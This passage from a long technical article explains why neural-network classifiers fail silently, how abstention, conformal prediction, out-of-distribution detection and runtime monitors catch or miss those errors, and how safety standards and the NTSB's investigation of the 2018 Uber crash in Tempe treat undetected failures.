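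There is similar evidence from classifiers that screen text for harmful content. Sahoo and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in the numerical representation of the text made accuracy collapse while confidence stayed high (cited in Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*).

### Declining to answer

The usual way to act on a confidence score is *abstention*. The system answers when the score is above a threshold and otherwise declines, so that a person or a fallback can take over. This tends to raise the accuracy of the remaining answers, at least on average.

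In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how letting a network decline to answer when its confidence is low affects the worst-performing group. They used five datasets on which networks are known to rely on shortcuts, including Waterbirds and the CelebA photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities. Average accuracy rose on all five as the networks answered fewer questions.

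Worst-group accuracy, by contrast, fell on CelebA, so the more confident the network was about someone in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, chest X-rays and online comments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a task with pairs of sentences, when the network answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

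An invented classifier shows how this can happen. It sees 1,000 images, of which 950 belong to group A and 50 to group B.

| | Right, before | Wrong, before | Accuracy, before | Right, after | Wrong, after | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 855 | 95 | 90.0% | 690 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 40.0% | 5 | 15 | 25.0% |
| Everyone | 875 | 125 | 87.5% | 695 | 25 | 96.5% |

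"After" means after the classifier has declined its low-confidence cases. In group A, most mistakes have low confidence, so the threshold removes them. In group B, most of the confident answers are wrong. A shortcut can easily cause this. If a network treats forest as strong evidence for a landbird, it will be most confident in mislabeling a waterbird as a landbird when the trees behind it are clearest.

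Jones and colleagues analysed this with a number called the *margin*, which is the confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes every answer whose margin lies between −τ and τ, where τ is the threshold. If F(t) is the share of margins below t, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

accuracy(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Accuracy at a confidence threshold τ is the number of confident right answers divided by the number of all confident answers. A margin is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. If the margins follow a bell curve, or any of a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy provably rises with τ when it starts above 50% and falls when it starts below. Real margins are often lopsided, and the proof doesn't explain the mixed results on the Waterbirds dataset.

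Even a group whose accuracy starts above 50% can fall further behind the others. The researchers compared each network with an imaginary system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the network at each threshold but spread its abstentions evenly over the groups. The real networks did substantially worse than this on the worst group, and abstention helped most where accuracy was already high.

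Group-robust training, which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, removed most of the problem, and worst-group accuracy rose steadily as the network declined more cases. This training requires group labels. A hospital without them that sets a confidence threshold and checks only average accuracy would see that average improve, but the tool's confident mistakes in group B would not reach the doctor who reviews the declined cases.

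### Lists of answers with an average guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers, long enough to include the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In a simple version, engineers take held-out examples with known answers and record the network's confidence in the right class for each. They then find the level that this confidence met or exceeded in 90% of the examples, with a small correction for the number of examples. If that level is 20%, the system lists every class to which the network gives at least 20% confidence.

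With the softmax results in the first table, the list would contain only "pedestrian". If the confidences were 50%, 35% and 15%, it would contain "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A system can abstain when the list has several entries or none, as Leong's does.

The method mathematically guarantees that the list contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the held-out examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool satisfies this condition. The guarantee holds even if the network's confidence isn't calibrated, but a bad network produces longer lists.

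But the 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 92.6% of a group that supplies 95% of the inputs, and for 40% of a group that supplies the other 5%:

0.95 × 92.6% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 90%

Out of 1,000 inputs, the list leaves out the right answer for about 70 of the 950 in the large group and 30 of the 50 in the small one. Overall coverage is about 90%, as guaranteed, even though the list leaves out the right answer for most inputs in the small group. If that group grew to half of all inputs, overall coverage would drop to about 66%. The guarantee would no longer apply, because the new inputs wouldn't be exchangeable with the old ones.

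Engineers can set a separate level for each group, which restores 90% in both. To do that, they have to know the groups in advance, collect enough examples of each and work out which group a new input belongs to.

When the inputs shift, the standard correction gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new data, which restores the guarantee if the weights are right. Leong tried it on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models. The software found the weights by training a second program to tell old prompts from new ones, using the classifier's internal features. For three of the four classifiers, this program separated the two sets perfectly, which drove every weight down to the minimum allowed. All the old examples then counted equally, so the correction had no effect, and the software gave no error message.

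The component meant to guard against silent failures itself failed silently. Compressing the features to 32 numbers beforehand raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this on only one of the study's five kinds of shift.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A system could also reject unfamiliar inputs regardless of the network's output. *Out-of-distribution detection* methods try to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Some use the confidence score. Others compare the network's internal features for a new input with those for its training examples, and reject the input if they are too far apart.

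Methods that use a network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs can also fail, because a network learns only the features that its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A method based on feature distance had an AUC of 0.54 at picking out the dogs, barely better than guessing, because telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs.

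Adding an "other" class works when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another approach, training a network to give low confidence scores to a wide range of odd pictures, made it more than 10% less accurate on distorted versions of the things it was supposed to recognise.

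Performance improves with model size, but slowly. On one difficult set of unfamiliar images, even the largest version of Meta's DINOv2 produced features that overlapped with those of familiar images. The researchers estimate that this overlap alone lowers the AUC of any feature-based method by about five points.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would be the wrong goal. Safety depends on whether the network is wrong, and it can be wrong about a familiar kind of input and right about an unusual one. The researchers simulated a perfect detector by using the known source of each image, and counted how many of the network's errors it would stop. They tested two networks for each of 27 sets of unusual images.

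The perfect detector missed the network's mistakes on ordinary test images because it correctly accepted those images as familiar. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject many right answers. In one of the study's examples, a network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of the same images brightened by a factor of two. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would reject about four right answers for every mistake it stopped. Accuracy fell to 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at four, with no obvious brightness at which the images stopped being familiar.

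Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-guided landing, makes the same distinction. There is still a case for rejecting some unusual inputs, because researchers can count errors only on images with known correct answers, and they have no such images for conditions nobody foresaw.

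### Two failure predictors from 2026

Some recent monitors learn directly from a network's past failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes one that predicts when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed a person. The monitor passes each image through YOLOv8 and DINO, an earlier general vision model in the same family as DINOv3. It reduces the internal features from each model to a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists.

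The researchers trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs, each labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone in it. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 found everyone and large when it missed someone. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the ordinary photographs in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found, first in all images and then in the images that each monitor accepted.

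| Images | No monitor | Rejecting unusual images | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The middle method rejects images whose features are far from those of the nearest training images. It barely helped on ordinary photographs, as expected from Guérin and colleagues' argument, because YOLOv8 was missing people in familiar scenes. The failure predictor cut the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%. Some of that gain may come from rejecting crowded pictures, where the detector is most likely to miss at least one person.

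The six unfamiliar kinds of image were cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather. On these, the failure predictor lost most of its advantage, and YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people in the images the predictor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results don't support this for the new kinds. In bad weather, which matters most for a vehicle, the predictor reduced misses by about a sixth.

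A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for continuous use. At ten images a second, it would produce about 30 false alarms a minute if nearly every scene were safe, though these would tend to cluster because successive images are so similar. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes extra time, and Zimmermann and colleagues left measuring that delay to future work.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for warning signs of failure inside OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks with normal images, and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

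The researchers recorded the activity in one of the network's internal layers at every step. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to distinguish the 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps. The best probe distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps in failed attempts with an AUC of 0.972. A simpler check, which measured how much the robot's chosen movements varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

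The AUC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would work on new attempts. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and describe the result as a separation found in hindsight. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUC fell to 0.689. The probe may partly detect image damage or task progress rather than an approaching failure.

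The researchers then chose an alarm threshold that 5% of the steps with normal images would exceed. With nothing covering the camera, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, and the robot paused whenever a warning was active. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with normal images, but a single failure can't account for three warnings. Mahato and Ren call the threshold a calibration rule and not a safety guarantee, partly because successive steps depend on each other, which breaks the usual assumption behind conformal prediction.

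## How safety engineering treats undetected failures

Engineers who build emergency shut-down systems have dealt with silent failures for decades. Their main standard, IEC 61508, separates failures that equipment detects in itself from those it doesn't, and engineers can calculate how much risk the undetected ones add. The same distinction applies to neural networks, but most of the calculation doesn't, and newer standards for road vehicles are an attempt to address this.

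### Safe, detected and undetected failures

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people, such as railway signalling and the shut-down systems of chemical plants. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted whether such systems should use them. One worry was that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until particular operating conditions triggered it.

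Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a storage tank. An ordinary control system fills the tank, and a separate safety system stops the flow if it is about to overflow. The safety system has a level sensor, a small computer and a shut-off valve, and it can fail in several ways:

- The sensor reports a full tank when the tank is half empty, and the valve closes. This is a *safe failure*. It interrupts production, but the tank can't overflow.
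- The sensor's wire breaks, and the computer notices the missing signal and sounds an alarm. This is a *dangerous detected* failure. The system can no longer stop an overflow, but the operators know it.
- The valve rusts open. This is a *dangerous undetected* failure, because nothing looks different until the valve has to close.

Some failures are hard to classify as safe or dangerous. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* describes a toxic-gas meter with a stuck digit that makes it read 1% too low, within its stated accuracy of 2%. Under the standard's 2010 edition, a failure is safe only if it makes a shut-down more likely. This one makes a shut-down slightly less likely, so a strict reader would call it dangerous.

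Detection matters because it allows a fallback. If the operators stop filling the tank while a technician replaces the wire, the broken sensor doesn't add to the risk of an overflow. Even if they keep filling it, the tank is unprotected only during the repair, which often takes a few hours. A rusted valve leaves it unprotected until the next test or the next near-overflow, whichever comes first.

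### Calculating the risk

Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate of λ_DU per hour. A technician tests the system every T hours and repairs anything broken. The probability that the system has failed by time t after a test is about λ_DU × t. This grows from zero to λ_DU × T just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ_DU × T / 2

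A *demand* is an occasion when the safety system has to act. For example, a system might have no self-diagnosis, yearly tests (so T is 8,760 hours), and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Its average probability of failing on a demand would be 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.044, which is roughly one demand in 23.

If self-diagnosis immediately detects 90% of the dangerous failures, λ_DU falls to 10⁻⁶ and the probability to about 0.0044, or one demand in 228. If each repair takes eight hours, the detected failures add only 9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8, or about 0.00007. The equipment breaks as often as before but is about a tenth as likely to be out of action when needed.

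IEC 61508 grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a probability of failure between 0.01 and 0.1 falls in the SIL 1 band, and one between 0.001 and 0.01 falls in the SIL 2 band. Self-diagnosis therefore moves the example system up one band, but to qualify for a SIL, a system must also meet requirements on its design and development.

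The formula also holds only if the test finds every fault. In an example from the same guide, a pressure-protection system with three sensors and two valves reduces risk by a factor of more than 700 if its yearly tests are perfect. But a typical valve test doesn't check for internal leaks, which account for 15% of valve failures in the guide's data. Allowing for faults that the tests miss lowers the factor to 295. A missed fault remains until someone replaces the part or restores it to new condition. A speech recogniser's test set has a similar gap if it contains no recordings of children.

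### Why a network's errors don't fit the formula

The formula describes random hardware failures, which come from wear and ageing. IEC (2022) contrasts them with *systematic failures*, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* explains that a software bug is present from the start and causes a failure when certain input data activate it. A network that mislabels a puffin in a forest fails in the same way, because the photograph triggers the error without any change in the network's weights.

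Systematic failures are common in ordinary control systems too. In a study cited by IEC, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents and found that a faulty specification was the main cause of 44%. In more than 60% of the incidents, the cause was present before the system entered service. Engineers often can't give systematic failures a meaningful rate, so IEC 61508 deals with them mainly through rules for how people specify, write and check a system. Those rules are hard to apply to a neural network's weights, because nobody wrote them by hand.

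A constant failure rate describes a neural network poorly because the network's errors depend on its inputs. A detector might miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 20 in sun glare. If 0.1% of pedestrians appear in glare, it would miss about one in 6,700 overall. On a westbound commute at sunset, where 5% appear in glare, it would miss about one in 385, a 17-fold increase with no change to the car.

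A valve that closes during a test is working that day, so the risk that it has failed unnoticed starts again from near zero. Testing an unchanged network on the same images every month doesn't reset its risk in this way, because the results will be the same each time. New images can reveal new weaknesses, but shortening the test interval T doesn't reduce the risk by itself.

Random faults also tend to occur one at a time. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a component with a rate of two undetected failures per million hours passes about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. At a site with 25 of these components, testing would reveal a broken one roughly every two years, and the other 24 would usually still work. But if 10,000 cars run the same weights, they all have the same weakness in glare until the developer updates every car.

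The formula also doesn't fit driving, because HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits it to systems that face no more than one demand a year, and a car's camera network works continuously. For continuous use, engineers instead calculate dangerous failures per hour, which still requires a stable rate.

The distinction between detected and undetected failures remains useful, but an average detection rate can mislead. If self-diagnosis catches 90% of a valve's failures, the 10% it misses come at unpredictable times. A monitor with the same detection rate for a network's errors may miss every error in one kind of scene and catch all the others. Developers therefore need to measure detection, as well as accuracy, separately for each group of inputs.

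### When the backup fails too

Engineers often install two channels, either of which can stop the process alone. If the channels fail independently, the average probability that both are out of action is (λ_DU × T)² / 3. But a power cut, a bad batch of parts or a careless technician can disable both at once, which is a *common-cause failure*. If a fraction β of failures affects both channels, the formula becomes

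average probability ≈ ((1 − β) × λ_DU × T)² / 3 + β × λ_DU × T / 2

Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* gives typical values of β between 1% and 10%. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour in each channel.

| Set-up | Average probability of failure | Fails on about one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, no self-diagnosis | 0.044 | 23 |
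| One channel, 90% detected | 0.0044 | 228 |
| Two such channels, independent | 0.000026 | 39,000 |
| Two such channels, β = 10% | 0.00046 | 2,200 |

An independent second channel would cut the probability by a factor of about 170. If the two channels share 10% of their failures, the factor drops to less than 10, and the shared failures account for about 95% of the remaining risk.

Two neural networks can share far more than 10% of their failures, even if they never influence each other. Suppose both have the same error rate e in each group, and their errors are independent within a group. Averaged over all the groups, weighted by size, the chance that both are wrong is the average of e², which equals

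(average error)² + variance of the error rate between groups

The second term is zero only if the networks do equally well on every group. For example, suppose 10% of pedestrians are in glare, and two pedestrian detectors each miss half of those pedestrians and none elsewhere. Each detector misses 5% of pedestrians overall. Both miss the same person in 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, of cases, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The second detector therefore fails in half of the cases where the first one does.

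Networks trained on similar data tend to do badly on the same groups. All five companies' speech recognisers in the 2020 study did worse on Black speakers, and the background is a useful shortcut for any bird classifier trained on the usual photographs. Adding a second network still helps, because copies trained with different random seeds make partly different mistakes, but it helps much less than multiplying the two error rates implies.

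A backup works better if it uses different information from the main system, such as radar instead of a camera. Separate components aren't enough if they share an input. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose map is out of date. The planning network chooses a route through a blocked aisle, and the motor controller accepts the route because the controller uses the same map.

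### Hazards without any fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A camera network can miss a pedestrian in low sun without any such fault, because every component is working as designed. ISO 21448, whose first edition dates from 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The low sun is a *triggering condition*, which exposes a weakness in the design or specification. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems able to drive itself.

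ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can reduce a known hazard by improving the sensor, slowing the car or keeping it off certain roads. They have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, then show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, but test driving can put an upper bound on how often they cause hazardous events. If a fleet drives N hours without a hazardous event, the true rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10 million hours, the fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without an event. The bound applies only to the network tested and to the mix of roads and weather in those hours.

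Engineers can reduce the problem by restricting the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they design an automated system to work. For a car, it may specify types of road, a top speed, daylight and weather. Excluding fog removes a difficult group from the system's inputs if the car can recognise fog and has a fallback for when it forms during a journey. But engineers can't exclude a difficult group that nobody has identified, such as pedestrians who look like statues.

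ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies specifically to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard. The specification covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's inadequate outputs and by errors in how people built the system. According to Yang and Wang, it also calls for monitoring throughout the vehicle's life, which matters because some weaknesses appear only in use. It addresses machine learning in general and doesn't go into detail on particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

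UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. The standard lists topics the argument must address but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal errors in the argument once the vehicle is on the road. For instance, if the case relies on detecting nearly all pedestrians at night, the company must keep checking that its vehicles do so.

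IEC 61508 is changing more slowly, and the 2010 edition is still current. Voting on the first part of a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new first part clarifies how AI fits within its scope but mostly refers readers to outside guidance on AI. According to IEC, the second part adds requirements on self-diagnosis and common-cause failures.

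### A monitor built from a written rule

The runtime monitor that Yang and Wang tested on a simulated car came from their method, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). The monitor checks the network's outputs against written safety rules without examining the network's internal workings.

Engineers start with a hazard, such as failing to see a pedestrian, and turn it into a rule with distances, times and thresholds. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for specifying how measurements may change over time. In one of the paper's examples, whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. The engineers then try to break the rule in simulation with rain, glare and failing sensors, and adjust the thresholds if the alarm sounds too often or too rarely.

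Software then converts the rule into a small program that runs beside the network. The program stores only the recent data the rule needs, so its workload per video frame stays constant. In the test, it used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network and less than a megabyte of memory.

According to the paper's summary, FAME detected "93.5% of critical safety violations". This is the 29 out of 31 failed runs described earlier, from 100 simulated scenes that the researchers deliberately made difficult. It covers one rule and one detector, YOLOv4. Even for similar scenes, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 99%, because there were only 31 failures.

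The violations also varied in seriousness. In one run, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network failed to detect a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. In another, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but it still detected the person. Like the gas meter's stuck digit, the drop in confidence reduced the margin of safety and may or may not count as a dangerous failure.

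The monitor detected the glare because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared from the network's output without leaving the zone. If the network never detected a pedestrian, the monitor would have no track to check, and both would fail from a common cause.

In both missed failures, the network mislabelled the pedestrian. The researchers propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of what every object is. A car on a real street would need another source of information, such as a heat sensor, to check it.

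This also weakens the paper's argument about certification. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict safety requirement between two components if they are sufficiently independent. Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor, but a monitor that relies on the network's own detections may not be independent enough.

### False alarms and the choice of fallback

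A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. IEC 61508 classifies a needless shut-down as a safe failure, which makes sense for a tank that can stand idle, but braking for no reason on a motorway can cause a collision. Uber built a delay into its test cars' emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and Tesla drivers have complained of unexpected braking.

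FAME raised no false alarms in 100 simulated drives under normal conditions. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per drive. If each drive lasted a minute, that would allow about two false alarms an hour.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a much better monitor, because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose the network fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours and the monitor gives a false alarm once every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours, the monitor would give about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. A driver who had heard that many false alarms might well ignore the real one.

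How sensitive the monitor should be depends on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the probability that the network really is failing, M the harm from ignoring a real failure, and F the harm from a needless fallback. If the fallback would prevent the harm, using it is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If the fallback is slowing down gently, M might be 1,000 times F, and the car should slow down once p reaches 0.1%. If the fallback is hard braking in traffic, M might be only ten times F, and the threshold rises to about 9%. Yang and Wang describe similar options, in which a vehicle stops, switches to a backup system, or slows down and asks the driver to take over. They consider a simple controller without AI a more robust backup than a second AI model.

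The alarm also has to leave enough time for the fallback. Or estimates the distance a machine needs to stop as

stopping distance = v × τ + v² / (2a) + safety margin

where v is its speed, τ the delay before braking starts and a the braking deceleration. For a car at 50 km/h with a half-second delay and good brakes on a dry road (a = 7 metres per second squared), this comes to about 21 metres without any margin. A pedestrian who enters FAME's 30-metre zone directly ahead is then only two-thirds of a second away from being too close for the car to stop. At 80 km/h the car needs about 46 metres, so even an instant alarm at 30 metres would be too late to prevent a collision by braking alone. FAME's 93.5% counts broken rules that the monitor flagged, which isn't the same as collisions it would have prevented.

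Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback for a car, though a car stopped in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new danger. An aeroplane in flight has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so its fallback must include working controls and another way to navigate. If the only alternative is a forced landing as dangerous as the suspected failure, F equals M, and the aeroplane should attempt the landing only if the network is more likely than not to be failing.

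## Driverless cars: the Tempe death and the Austin school buses

Uber's self-driving test cars relied on a person in the driver's seat to take over when the system failed. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its alert sounded a fifth of a second before the impact. Since 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. At least one of the taxis had first stopped and requested advice from a person.

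### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing on foot from the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's record of the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

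| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Lidar first detects her, as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
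| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

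Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. A car at that speed needs about 39 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and hard braking, so this one could still have stopped in time until about two seconds before the impact.

### Why a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its *goal* and its *tracking history*. The goal depended on the object's label, so the software normally expected an object labelled as a vehicle to continue along its lane. The tracking history was the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

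Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Suppose a walker is 4.0 metres from the car's lane, then 3.3 metres half a second later, and 2.6 metres half a second after that. At that pace, she will reach the lane in just under two seconds. If the label changes at the third position, the software has only that position and cannot calculate her speed, so it predicts that she will stay where she is.

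In Tempe, the software changed its label for the pedestrian 4.2 seconds before impact, several times over the next second and a half, and again at 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds. Twice a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, but it then predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The steering plan at 1.5 seconds also failed to account for her crossing. It treated her as stationary and would have taken the car to her right, the direction she was walking.

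The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. A correct label alone might therefore not have been enough. But if the software had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it could have used her measured speed to project a path across the road, even without a goal.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. That version identified the victim as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the tracking fix contributed.

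Few road users push bicycles across a road at night, and those who do look partly like pedestrians and partly like cyclists. But the NTSB gives no error rate for this group, so the Tempe crash can't show whether Uber's software did unusually badly on them.

The changing labels were a sign of trouble. A runtime monitor could have detected any object near the car's path whose label kept changing, and slowed the car until the label settled. This might not have been practical if labels changed often in ordinary traffic, since each harmless change could have caused a false alarm.

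### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, during which it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

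According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

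A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, but the limit on how fast braking could build up meant the car needed well over a second to reach that rate. With that limit still in place, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if she had been in its path.

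Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With all three changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed a little above 20 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

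Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. Volvo designed the system to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when braking would have started, so the real result could have been worse. Still, Volvo's system was a second safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's labels, and the NTSB found that switching it off without fully replacing it had increased the risk.

### How the NTSB divided the causes

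The NTSB separated the software's errors from the failures of the people meant to guard against them. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had put the phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards that spot. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

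The NTSB also held that Uber should have expected such inattention. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely needs them, which researchers call *automation complacency*. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had put two people in each car but cut this to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from its inward-facing cameras. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

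The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention that the software mislabeled the pedestrian. The agency expected a system in development to make mistakes, and judged Uber on whether it had other layers of protection to catch them. Safety engineers take the same approach to a valve that may rust open.

In Tempe, the operator was almost the only such layer, and the software did not alert her until it was too late. An alert at the start of the braking delay would have come 1.2 seconds before the impact. She took about a second to turn the wheel after looking up, so even that alert would probably not have prevented the collision. A useful alert would have had to come while the software still predicted that the object would stay out of the car's way.

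### School buses that the cars recognised

Waymo's taxis have no operator in the driver's seat. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta.

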